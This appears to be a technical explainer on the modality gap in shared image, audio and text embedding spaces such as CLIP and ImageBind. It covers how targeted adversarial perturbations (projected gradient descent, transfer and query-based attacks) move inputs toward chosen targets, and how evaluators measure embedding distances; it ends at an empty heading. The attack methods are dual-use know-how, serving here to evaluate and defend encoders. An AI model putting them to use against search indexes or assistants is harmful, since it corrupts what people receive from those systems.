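# The modality gap and targeted adversarial inputs in shared embedding spaces

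## Shared embedding spaces and targeted perturbations

A shared embedding space is a vector space in which a program can directly compare inputs of different kinds, or modalities, such as photographs, sound recordings and sentences. A neural network called an encoder converts each input into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that gives the input's position in the space. A good encoder places related inputs close together. For example, it places a photograph of a dog near the sentence "a photo of a dog" and, if it also handles sound, near a recording of barking.

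Most encoders of this type scale every embedding to length 1, so only its direction carries information. The usual measure of closeness is then cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space in the image-text encoder CLIP, and they named this separation the modality gap. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the mean image embedding and mean text embedding were 0.82 apart. The gap may matter for security because an attacker can alter an image slightly so that its embedding moves toward a chosen text, and the gap seems to increase the distance it has to move.

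### Contrastive training

OpenAI's CLIP set the pattern for the encoders that followed. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. At each step they took a batch of N matched pairs and compared every image with every text. Of the N² pairings, N are real and the rest are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. The batch size was 32,768, which makes just over a billion pairings per step.

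For the i-th image in the batch, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$-\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau}+e^{s_{i2}/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_{iN}/\tau}}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the i-th image and the j-th text, which equals the dot product of their embeddings because all the embeddings have length 1. The fraction p_i is the share of probability that falls on the correct text, out of all the texts in the batch. A second term does the same for each text against all the images, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how sharply the fraction responds to differences in similarity. In CLIP it ended training at 1/100, and at that value a lead of only 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favour of the correct text by about 22,000.

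So a matched pair only needs a higher similarity than the wrong pairings around it, even if that similarity is low in absolute terms. Real values are low. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels in the encoder ImageBind.

A downstream system is any system that works from the embedding rather than the original input. The simplest is a zero-shot classifier, which embeds a sentence for each possible label and gives an image the label whose sentence embedding is nearest to the image's. Search engines rank stored items by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Captioners and image generators feed the embedding into another network that produces text or a picture.

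### The encoder families

In *AudioCLIP*, Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021) added an audio encoder to CLIP and trained the model directly on all three pairings (text with audio, image with audio, and text with image). They used sound clips, video frames and labels from a large collection of YouTube excerpts.

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby et al., 2023) covers six modalities: images and video, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. In training, each of the other five was paired only with images. Audio and text were therefore never paired with each other, and they align only indirectly, through images. Even so, ImageBind matched 66.9% of the clips in a 50-class test of environmental sounds to the right text label, close to the 68.6% for AudioCLIP, which had trained on sounds and labels together.

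*LanguageBind* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used text as the anchor. It froze a text encoder, trained encoders for video, audio, depth and infrared directly against it, and reported audio accuracy 23.8 percentage points above ImageBind's on the same environmental sounds.

These are all older designs, with a separate encoder for each modality. The newer approach converts a multimodal large language model into a single encoder for all modalities. Google opened such a model to developers in March 2026, and *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) presents it as a single space for text, images, video, audio and documents. The technical report of the same name (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one transformer that processes the tokens of every modality, averages its outputs and projects the average to a vector of 3,072 numbers. The training loss is still contrastive, with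 cosine similarities and a temperature as in CLIP. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) takes a similar approach, starting from Qwen-Omni, which takes in text, images, audio and video through one module.

Attack research has not caught up with this change. As late as November 2026, *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) ran its experiments on OpenAI's original CLIP weights and on ImageBind. Figures from those two encoders are the best available baseline, but the models are three to five years old, and applying the figures to a single-model encoder would require new measurements.

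### Targeted perturbations and the budget ε

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, small enough that a person would still recognise the original, which leads a model to a wrong result. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, distinguish untargeted attacks, where any wrong result will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker has fixed the result in advance. In a shared embedding space, a targeted perturbation is a small bounded change to an image or sound that moves its embedding toward a chosen input in another modality. If x is the clean input, y the target and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

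$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(y)\big) \quad \text{with no entry of } \delta \text{ larger than } \varepsilon$$

where f and g are the encoders for the two modalities. The cosine in this expression is the target alignment.

In an audio example, Zhang and colleagues perturbed a recording of a barking dog so that its embedding moved step by step toward that of a text about a classical concert. The recording still sounded much like the original to a listener, but downstream systems came to treat it as concert music. The attacker needs no knowledge of those systems, since each receives only the embedding. The target can also be in a modality that the final application does not accept. For example, a text can be the target in an attack on a tool that takes images and produces speech. Such attacks are a practical concern for search indexes, recommenders and assistants, which routinely embed material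 from strangers.

The perturbation budget ε limits how much each input value may change. A colour value in a digital image has 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 16/255, each colour value may go up or down by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values. Each change shifts the embedding very little, but an attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each value so that the shifts add up.

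Zhang and colleagues call 16/255 the standard perturbation bound and tested values from 1/255 to 32/255. Sawai and Zhou allowed 32/255, while *RLBind* (Lu, 2025), a study of defences for LanguageBind, used 2/255 and 4/255. Even at these smaller bounds, untargeted attacks cut the undefended encoder's image accuracy from 74% to 9% and 3%, respectively. Success rates measured at different bounds are therefore weak evidence of which encoder is more vulnerable.

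Audio budgets are even harder to compare, because the same budget allows quite different changes depending on what it applies to. Zhang and colleagues used budgets between 0.005 and 0.5, which apply to a spectrogram (a grid of loudness by frequency and time) for ImageBind and to the sound wave itself for AudioCLIP.

ε also does not measure how noticeable a change is to a person. A shift of 16 levels is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this kind of limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future work.

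### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the usual way to search for a perturbation within the budget. It uses the gradient to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel or audio value would bring the embedding closer to the target. It moves every value a small step in that direction, then returns any value that has moved more than ε from its original to that limit. This last step is the "projection", and the whole process repeats.

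According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), projected gradient descent has become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The case for relying on it comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. However, their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and they acknowledged that the search might miss isolated, stronger perturbations. A perturbation that reaches the target therefore proves that one exists within the budget, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because it may only have needed more steps or a different starting point.

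### Levels of access

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can see of the encoder.

An attacker with full access (often called "white-box" access) has the encoder's parameters and can compute gradients directly. This is the realistic assumption for ImageBind, AudioCLIP and any other encoder whose weights are public. This access covers only the encoder. In Sawai and Zhou's set-up, for instance, the attacker has full access to the encoder but cannot see the downstream systems or their outputs while constructing the perturbation.

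In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an encoder they have full access to, then uses it against a different target encoder. Success depends heavily on how closely the two encoders are related. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on a vision-transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP models. All of them also fooled a classifier built on ImageBind, but none fooled an OpenCLIP model with a different architecture. This is probably because Girdhar and colleagues took ImageBind's image and text encoders from OpenCLIP and left them frozen. Zhang and colleagues also optimised perturbations on both OpenCLIP models at once, and these worked on both. Keeping an encoder secret may therefore offer little protection if it is built on a public one.

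An attacker with query-only access, like an ordinary customer of a commercial service, can submit inputs and receive embeddings but has no gradients. The attacker can still try random changes and keep the ones that raise target alignment, but this takes many queries. Zhang and colleagues also started the query search from a perturbation they had prepared on public encoders, and used this combined method against Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding service.

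### Why a wide gap might protect

A clean image's embedding lies in the image region of the space, and a text target lies in the text region. If the regions are far apart, a perturbation of limited size might not move the image's embedding far enough to reach the target. By this reasoning, a wide modality gap would be a kind of natural defence, and a defender could rank encoders by the size of their gaps.

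Zhang and colleagues offered a version of this idea to explain why their attack on ImageBind aligned thermal images less closely with their targets than colour photographs. The thermal images began with an average target alignment of 0.05, against 0.09 for the photographs. With a budget of 16/255, the thermal images reached only 0.42, while the photographs reached 0.96. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the lower start made thermal images less susceptible, but they also pointed out that a thermal image has one channel where a colour image has three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change. The thermal encoder is also a different network, trained on much less data, and may respond less to small changes. The starting difference of 0.04 looks too small to account for a final difference of more than 0.5. Despite the lower alignment, the thermal classifier, which had only two labels,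 "person" and "street", mislabelled every perturbed image from a budget of 8/255 upward.

Three quantities are at work in this example, and the gap bears directly on only the first. They are the starting distance between the clean input's embedding and the target's, the local sensitivity of the encoder (how far the embedding moves per unit of change in the input), and the point at which the embedding counts as having arrived. To a first approximation,

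$$\varepsilon_{\text{needed}} \approx \frac{\text{starting distance} - \text{distance that counts as arrival}}{\text{local sensitivity}}$$

Suppose an embedding has to move 0.6 closer to its target and moves 10 for each unit of ε. The attacker then needs a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. For an encoder with the same gap and twice the sensitivity, the attacker would need only about 8/255. Because sensitivity varies along the path, the formula is useful for identifying which factors matter but not for predicting a budget.

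Arrival is the least settled of the three because it depends on the downstream system. A zero-shot classifier outputs the attacker's label once that label is the nearest, which can happen at the modest similarities typical of ordinary matched pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an image generator needed the input to be closer to the target. Sawai and Zhou found that captioners produced the attacker's caption less often for some perturbed images after those images moved closer to the target text.

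## How to measure the distance between image, audio and text embeddings

An evaluator can measure the starting distance on clean data, before any attack, using only a set of paired inputs, the encoder and some arithmetic. Keeping measurements consistent is harder, because the result changes with the dataset and the wording of the text, and because researchers use "distance" for several different quantities.

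### Preparing the embeddings

The procedure begins with pairs of inputs that describe the same thing, such as photographs and their captions. The centroid distance is the Euclidean distance between the mean embeddings of each type of input. Liang and colleagues measured a centroid distance of 0.82 between CLIP's image and text embeddings, using 5,000 pairs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The pairs should resemble the inputs the deployed system will receive, since the same encoder can give quite different results on different collections. If possible, they should also be pairs the encoder was not trained on, because training pulls the embeddings of its own pairs together.

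Some collections have several captions per item. Clotho, a set of sound recordings, has five for each recording, and *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) formed its pairs by listing every recording five times. If an evaluator shuffles the rows of such a list to create unmatched pairs, some recordings will be paired with another of their own captions. Shuffling by recording instead of by row avoids this.

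Next, the evaluator chooses a text template, because a label such as "dog" has a different embedding alone than in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues put the labels of ImageNet, a photograph collection, into templates such as "A photo of a dog", but they embedded the labels of AudioSet, a sound collection, without a template. ImageBind's average cosine between sounds and their correct texts was 0.109 with these bare labels and 0.214 with full captions from AudioCaps, a captioned collection based on AudioSet. The two samples contained different recordings, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that shorter captions also lowered the agreement between image and text representations, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

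With encoders built on large language models, the template includes an instruction. *Efficient and High-Fidelity Omni Modality Retrieval* (Huynh, Luong and Shrivastava, 2026) describes OmniRet, an encoder for text, images and audio. In OmniRet, a search query includes a sentence explaining the task, but stored items do not. The same caption can therefore have one embedding as a query and another as a stored item, so the evaluator should record which one the attack would target.

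The evaluator then embeds everything with the deployed encoder, including its last layer, which projects each modality into the shared space. Finally, the evaluator divides each embedding by its length to scale it to length 1. ImageBind in particular needs this step. Zhang and colleagues found that modalities it had never trained on together, such as audio and text, have different normalisations.

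### Four measurements

Four numbers describe the clean embeddings.

| Measurement | How to compute it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cosine | Average cosine between each input and its own partner | How close the encoder places related inputs |
| Unmatched cosine | Average cosine between each input and another input's partner | Where a targeted attack typically starts |
| Centroid distance | Distance between the two mean embeddings | How large the offset between the modalities is |
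| Classifier accuracy | Share of new embeddings whose modality a linear classifier identifies correctly | Whether the two regions overlap |

A targeted attack starts from an unmatched pair, because an attacker has no reason to move a photograph of a dog toward the text "a photo of a dog". Zhang and colleagues reproduced this by shuffling their datasets so that each input received a random target. For ImageBind's images, the attack therefore began at an average cosine similarity of 0.089. An evaluator who measured from the matched pairs' value of 0.288 would underestimate the distance the attack has to cover.

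The unmatched cosines also varied around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they follow a normal distribution, about one pair in forty has a cosine above 0.19 before any attack. An attacker who can choose the image can look for such a pair, so the evaluator should keep the whole distribution, not just its mean.

The cosine similarities of matched and unmatched pairs are most useful when compared. If a change to an encoder moves every text closer to every image, both similarities rise, but the correct text is no easier to find. *Fill the Gap* (2025), a study of ways to reduce the modality gap, therefore compares the average image-text distance in matched pairs with the average across all possible pairs.

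An alternative to the centroid distance is the angle between the two mean embeddings, which Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) use in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. For a widely used version of CLIP, they found angles of 71 to 75 degrees on three image collections. The angle can mislead because it doesn't depend on how long the means are. When the embeddings of a modality point in many different directions, they largely cancel out and their mean is short. Two means of length 0.1 at an angle of 75 degrees are only 0.12 apart, though the angle alone would suggest a gap as wide as CLIP's.

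A linear classifier can test how well a flat boundary separates image embeddings from text embeddings. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that the boundary separates them completely. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier studies that found perfect separation between image and text embeddings.

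Perfect accuracy does not show how wide the gap is. A classifier could reach 100% with means only 0.01 apart if one coordinate were 0.01 higher in every text embedding than in every image embedding. Accuracy must also be measured on embeddings that the classifier did not train on. In a space of 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 513 points, however they are labeled, so a classifier trained on 100 images and 100 texts will separate them perfectly whether or not a gap exists. Both members of a pair should go into the same half of the data, either training or test.

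In *SLAP*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between music and text embeddings with both the centroid distance and a linear classifier. They scored the classifier on its own training data, which can only make the separation look stronger. Even so, they found almost no gap on two of their three datasets for an encoder trained without mismatched pairs. The low score is more convincing than a high one would have been, because the classifier could not tell the modalities apart even on examples it had trained on.

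### From cosine to distance

Studies of the gap usually report distances, and studies of attacks usually report cosines. Converting between them takes one line of algebra. For any two embeddings u and v,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v$$

When both have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and the dot product is the cosine, so

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(u,v)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|u-v\| = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

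| Cosine | Angle | Squared distance | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0 | Identical embeddings |
| 0.955 | 17° | 0.09 | 0.30 | ImageBind images after an attack at 16/255 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 0.40 | 66° | 1.20 | 1.10 | Matched sounds and captions in CLAP |
| 0.29 | 73° | 1.42 | 1.19 | Matched images and labels in ImageBind |
| 0.09 | 85° | 1.82 | 1.35 | Unmatched images and labels in ImageBind |
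| 0.01 | 89° | 1.98 | 1.41 | Unmatched sounds and labels in ImageBind |
| 0 | 90° | 2.00 | 1.41 | Embeddings at right angles |
| −1 | 180° | 4.00 | 2.00 | Opposite embeddings |

Starting from a distance of 1.35, the attack in the second row brought the images to within about 0.30 of their targets.

A distance of 1.41 is normal for unrelated directions, although the maximum is 2. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* that two random vectors of length 1 in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and so about √2 apart. ImageBind's unmatched sounds and labels are thus about as far apart as random vectors. Other encoders can differ little from this starting distance unless they place unmatched pairs at clearly positive or negative cosines.

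### How much of the starting distance comes from the gap

The starting distance comes partly from the separation between the regions the modalities occupy and partly from the spread of embeddings within each region. A short calculation separates these two contributions.

Let u be the embedding of a random image and v that of a text chosen independently. Call their means m_u and m_v, and let g = m_u − m_v, so that the length of g is the centroid distance. Then

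$$u-v = g + (u-m_u) - (v-m_v)$$

Squaring this and averaging over all pairs removes the cross terms, because the deviations from each mean average to zero and the two choices are independent. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\|u-v\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|u-m_u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|v-m_v\|^2$$

The last two terms are the spread of each modality. For embeddings of length 1, the spread is 1 − ‖m_u‖² for images and 1 − ‖m_v‖² for texts. The squared length ‖m_u‖² is also the average cosine between the embeddings of two random images. As a modality's embeddings become more similar, their mean gets longer and their spread falls from near 1 toward 0.

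For CLIP's image and text encoders, Liang and colleagues report average cosines of 0.47 between images and 0.51 between texts. They seem to have taken these embeddings before the projection into the shared space, so combining them with the centroid distance of 0.82 gives an illustration and not a measurement. The calculation is

$$0.82^2 + (1-0.47) + (1-0.51) = 0.67 + 0.53 + 0.49 = 1.69$$

The gap accounts for 0.67 of the 1.69, or about 40%. The typical distance between an unmatched image and text is the square root of 1.69, which is 1.30. If the two means coincided and the spreads stayed the same, the sum would be 1.02 and the distance 1.01, so removing the entire gap would shorten the starting distance by only about 22%. Most of that distance comes from the ordinary variation among images and among texts. In this example, even two random images are 1.03 apart.

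With the same numbers, the angle between the two means is 72 degrees. This is within the range that Yi and colleagues measured for CLIP, so the illustration is probably fairly realistic.

Gupta and colleagues published enough data to repeat the calculation with real measurements. They tested FLAVA, an image-text model, and LAION-CLAP, one of the audio-text encoders known as CLAP, which train on sounds and captions much as CLIP trains on images and text. Alongside the centroid distance they report a ratio called RelGap:

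$$\text{RelGap} = \frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}\|u-m_u\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|v-m_v\|^2\right)}}$$

RelGap is the centroid distance divided by the typical distance of an embedding from its own modality's mean. If R is RelGap, the gap's share of the mean squared distance is R²/(R² + 2). The last two columns of the table apply this calculation to the published figures.

| Encoder and dataset | Centroid distance | RelGap | Share due to the gap | Typical unmatched distance |
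|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA, COCO (images) | 0.810 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.40 |
| FLAVA, Flickr30k (images) | 0.731 | 0.891 | 28% | 1.37 |
| LAION-CLAP, Clotho (sounds) | 0.640 | 0.748 | 22% | 1.37 |
| LAION-CLAP, SoundDescs (sounds) | 0.488 | 0.521 | 12% | 1.41 |
| LAION-CLAP, AudioCaps (sounds) | 0.363 | 0.380 | 7% | 1.40 |

The centroid distance more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, while the typical unmatched distance stays between 1.37 and 1.41. For LAION-CLAP, the centroid distance is largest on Clotho, but unmatched pairs there are slightly closer together than on the other two datasets because the embeddings within each modality are less varied. An evaluator who used centroid distance to rank encoders by starting distance could easily get the order wrong.

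For matched pairs, the two deviations are no longer independent, since a sound and its caption tend to deviate from their means in related ways. The cross term then survives, and it raises the cosine:

$$\text{mean matched cosine} - \text{mean unmatched cosine} = \mathbb{E}\big[(u-m_u)\cdot(v-m_v)\big]$$

The offset g does not appear on the right-hand side, so the margin of matched pairs over unmatched ones measures how well the encoder relates the content of two modalities, independently of the offset between them.

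In *COMET*, Zhu and colleagues broke down the offset between the audio and text centroids (mean embeddings) by direction for CLAP encoders. Nearly all of it came from the first 100 or so directions, in embeddings of 768 or 1,024 numbers. The remaining directions mostly held variation specific to one modality. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the offset is only part of the modality gap, and that correcting it alone brings limited improvement in tasks such as audio captioning. Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for image-text encoders, although they found that the offset explained most of the gap. Two modalities can therefore have a small centroid distance and still have different distributions.

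### Measured values for clean inputs

The table below lists average cosines for unperturbed inputs, with the equivalent distances in brackets. The ImageBind and AudioCLIP values come from Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 samples from each dataset. The CLAP value comes from *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction* (Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues, 2024).

| Encoder | Pairing | Matched | Unmatched |
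|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Images and labels | 0.288 (1.19) | 0.089 (1.35) |
| ImageBind | Sounds and labels | 0.109 (1.34) | 0.011 (1.41) |
| ImageBind | Sounds and captions | 0.214 (1.25) | 0.025 (1.40) |
| ImageBind | Thermal images and labels | 0.076 (1.36) | 0.053 (1.38) |
| AudioCLIP | Images and labels | 0.145 (1.31) | 0.067 (1.37) |
| AudioCLIP | Sounds and labels | Not reported | 0.051 (1.38) |
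| AudioCLIP | Sounds and captions | Not reported | 0.083 (1.35) |
| LAION-CLAP and Microsoft's CLAP | Sounds and captions | About 0.4 (1.10) | Not reported |

In every row with both values, matched pairs are only slightly closer than unmatched ones. The largest difference in distance is 0.16, for ImageBind's images. A correct caption is therefore still far from its image, and an attack covers most of the distance to its target after it is already closer than a genuine match would be.

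Saijo and colleagues measured the cosine of 0.4 on AudioCaps. Both CLAP encoders were trained on that dataset, so the cosine is probably higher than it would be on new recordings. A cosine of 0.4 also doesn't mean that the encoder's sound and text embeddings are interchangeable. When Saijo and colleagues trained a system to extract sounds using only audio embeddings and then gave it text, it scored 5.1 decibels on AudioCaps, compared with 7.6 for a system trained on text.

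The calculation in the previous table gives a rough value for one of the missing entries. A typical unmatched distance of 1.40 for LAION-CLAP on AudioCaps corresponds to a cosine of about 0.02. By this estimate, the cosine for a correct caption is nearly 0.4 higher than for a random one, about twice the difference in ImageBind. However, the two studies may have used different versions of LAION-CLAP.

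All these encoders date from 2023 or earlier. There appear to be no published measurements of matched and unmatched cosines for the newer omni-modal encoders, which handle text, images, audio and video in one model. The papers that introduced *Ovis-Embedding* and OmniRet focus on retrieval accuracy, which depends on the order of the cosines, not their size.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the modalities still differ in these models. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *e5-omni* that recent omni-modal encoders have mismatched means and variances across modalities, and similarity scores on different scales. They gave their own model a separate temperature for each modality, all starting at 0.02 and ending training at about 0.013 for text and images and 0.022 for audio and video. The model averages the temperatures of the two inputs in a pair, so even within one model, the same cosine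 can mean different things for different pairs of modalities. A lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies the odds of a match by about 2,400 for a text and an image, but by only about 310 for a text and a sound.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* includes a recent image-text encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, but measures neighbour overlap instead of distance. The method finds each item's nearest neighbours among the images and, separately, among the texts, then counts how many the two lists share. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored higher than CLIP, but this score would stay the same if every text embedding moved by the same amount in the same direction, so it cannot be used to find the centroid distance or the starting distance. Evaluators of a current omni-modal encoder will have to measure those distances themselves until someone publishes them.

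### Errors and their symptoms

The most common mistake is to confuse a distance with its square. Liang and colleagues give 2(1 − cos) as the Euclidean distance, but it is the squared distance. Their centroid distance of 0.82 still seems to be unsquared, since it fits the angles that Yi and colleagues measured. Some studies, including *Fill the Gap*, instead use the cosine distance, which is 1 − cos. For an unmatched image and label in ImageBind, the Euclidean distance is 1.35, the squared distance is 1.82 and the cosine distance is 0.91.

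Readers can identify which measure was used from its value for unrelated inputs, which should be near 1.41 for Euclidean distance, 2 for squared distance and 1 for cosine distance. The choice of measure also changes how successful an attack looks. An attack that raises the cosine similarity from 0.089 to 0.955 reduces the squared distance to the target by 95% but the Euclidean distance by only 78%.

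Embeddings that do not have length 1 also cause errors. Two vectors at right angles with lengths 10 and 1 are about 10 apart, and nearly all of that distance comes from the longer vector's length. A distance above 2 always indicates this problem, because two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Embeddings that are too short are harder to notice. Gupta and colleagues added a small trainable layer to LAION-CLAP and compared two versions of its output on Clotho. The centroid distance was 0.514 with embeddings of length 1 and 0.007 with embeddings whose entries were all positive and added up to 1. Most of this apparent improvement was a change of scale, since the typical distance of an embedding from its own modality's mean also shrank, from about 0.75 to 0.015. RelGap fell only from 0.689 to 0.468.

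An evaluator can check the calculation with the equation for the mean squared distance. If the average covers every pairing of the n images and n texts, including the matched ones, the two sides of the equation should be equal in any sample, apart from rounding. If they are equal but the spreads differ from 1 − ‖m_u‖² and 1 − ‖m_v‖², the embeddings do not have length 1.

An evaluator can easily detect a changed template by also recording cosines within each modality. If the image-text cosines differ between two runs but the image-image cosines are the same, the cause must be a change in the text input, such as a different template, a missing instruction or captions cut to a different length.

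Small samples make the gap look wider than it is, because the sample means differ by chance. If two sets of 100 embeddings were drawn independently around the same mean, with the spreads of the CLIP example, their centroids would be about 0.10 apart. With 5,000 in each set, they would be about 0.014 apart. An error of this size matters little for a gap of 0.82, but a great deal for a claim that an encoder has no gap. An average cosine needs fewer samples. With 100 pairs, the standard deviation of 0.05 for ImageBind's images gives an uncertainty of only about ±0.01. For matched sounds and labels, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the uncertainty is about ±0.02 on an average of just 0.109.

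Comparing raw cosines between models is probably the most tempting error. If cosines are normally distributed, a rule that matches any image and label with a cosine above 0.2 would accept about 96% of correct pairs in ImageBind and about 3% in AudioCLIP. Even models with the same name can differ. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) reports average angles of 61 to 68 degrees between matched images and texts in CLIP, or cosines of about 0.37 to 0.48. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean similarity of 30.48 for COCO, which can't be a raw cosine because it is greater than 1. It is a cosine divided by the temperature, and at CLIP's temperature of 1/100 it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30.

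Dividing the difference between matched and unmatched cosines by the standard deviation of the unmatched cosines gives a fairer comparison. For images and labels, the difference is about 4 standard deviations in ImageBind and 2.6 in AudioCLIP. In ImageBind, it is about 2 for sounds with labels, 2.7 for sounds with captions, and only about 1 for thermal images.

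## Why the modalities stay apart, and what the offset does to rankings

Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matched images and texts together, so it is surprising that an offset between the two modalities remains. Their embeddings start out apart, and most explanations differ over why training fails to bring them together. The cause matters for robustness because it affects the direction of the offset. When a downstream system ranks candidates, such as labels or stored captions, only the directions in which the candidates differ affect the ranking. If the offset is orthogonal to all of those directions, an attacker can change the ranking without moving an input's embedding across the gap.

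### Two encoders, two cones

An untrained encoder gives nearly the same embedding to every input. In an image network with random weights, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between the embeddings of different photographs. They call this the cone effect, because the embeddings fill only a narrow cone. Training widens the cone but does not remove it. In a trained version of the network, the average was 0.56, and even the least similar pair among 5,000 photographs had a cosine of 0.23, well above the near-0 cosine of random directions.

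The cone comes from the structure of the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide random layer of this type very probably makes two vectors more similar, unless they already point in nearly the same direction. Each further layer repeats the effect. In their tests, networks without the nonlinear function showed little of this effect. With the sigmoid, another common nonlinear function, two layers reached an average cosine of 0.99. Random noise as input also produced a cone, so the content of the data is not the cause.

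The random starting weights determine where the cone points. Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times, ran the same data through each version and got 25 separate cones. Two encoders with different starting weights therefore put their embeddings in separate cones before training begins, even if both receive the same images. Liang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch, and its centroid distance at the start was 1.19.

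### How training can preserve the offset

The contrastive loss can nearly reach zero without closing the gap. Suppose every image has a cosine of 0.4 with its own text and 0.1 with each of the other 32,767 texts in a CLIP batch. At a temperature of 1/100, the loss is about 0.000000003, although matched pairs are still 1.10 apart. The gradient is also nearly zero, so training barely moves the pairs closer.

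Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, worked out what happens to the offset on the way to such a solution. They write the loss with squared distances, which for embeddings of length 1 is equivalent to using cosines at a rescaled temperature. Let x_k be the image embeddings and y_i the text embeddings. Gradient descent then moves each text in the direction

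$$\Delta y_i \;\propto\; (x_i-y_i)\;-\;\sum_k \frac{Q^x(k,i)+Q^y(k,i)}{2}\,(x_k-y_i)$$

Here Q^x(k,i) is the probability of text i when the loss compares image k with all the texts, and Q^y(k,i) is the probability of image k when it compares text i with all the images. The first term pulls the text toward its own image, and the sum pushes it away from the images in general. Let S_i be the total probability that text i receives from all the images. The average of S_i over the texts is 1, because each image's probabilities add up to 1. When S_i is above 1, the push is stronger than the pull.

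Their Theorem 3.1 covers the start of training. It assumes that each modality forms a tight cluster and that the clusters are much further apart than they are wide. Chowers and colleagues checked this on 50 random initialisations of CLIP and found that it held. With m_x and m_y as the two means and g = m_x − m_y as the offset, they show that

$$S_i \approx 1+\frac{2}{\tau}\; g\cdot(y_i-m_y)$$

A text slightly nearer to the images than the average text has S_i above 1 and moves away from them, while a text slightly further away has S_i below 1 and moves toward them. Both therefore move toward the text mean, and images move toward the image mean in the same way. Training first removes the variation within each modality along the gap, while the gap itself remains.

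Theorem 3.2 takes over once that variation has gone. Suppose that every image has the same coordinate a along some direction, and every text has the same coordinate b. Every difference x_k − y_i then has the component a − b in that direction, and the movement of text i along it is proportional to

$$(a-b)\;-\;\frac{S_i+1}{2}\,(a-b)\;=\;\frac{1-S_i}{2}\,(a-b)$$

If S_i equals 1 for every text, and the corresponding total equals 1 for every image, this movement is zero, so the difference a − b never changes. The matched pairs keep converging in every other direction. At the end, each image differs from its text by the same vector, which is perpendicular to every difference between two images or between two texts.

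The weak point is the condition that all these totals equal 1 (double stochasticity). It holds approximately late in training, when each item's probability falls almost entirely on its own partner, but not at the start. In some of Chowers and colleagues' simulations, the gap closed because the condition failed. This happened at temperatures of 1 and above, and also when both clusters began with no variation along the gap, because the early steps pushed the central points back further than those at the edges. The simulations also moved the embeddings directly, whereas real training changes a network's weights, which moves many embeddings at once. The theorems therefore explain how an orthogonal offset can arise, but do not guarantee one in a trained encoder.

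### How training can create a gap

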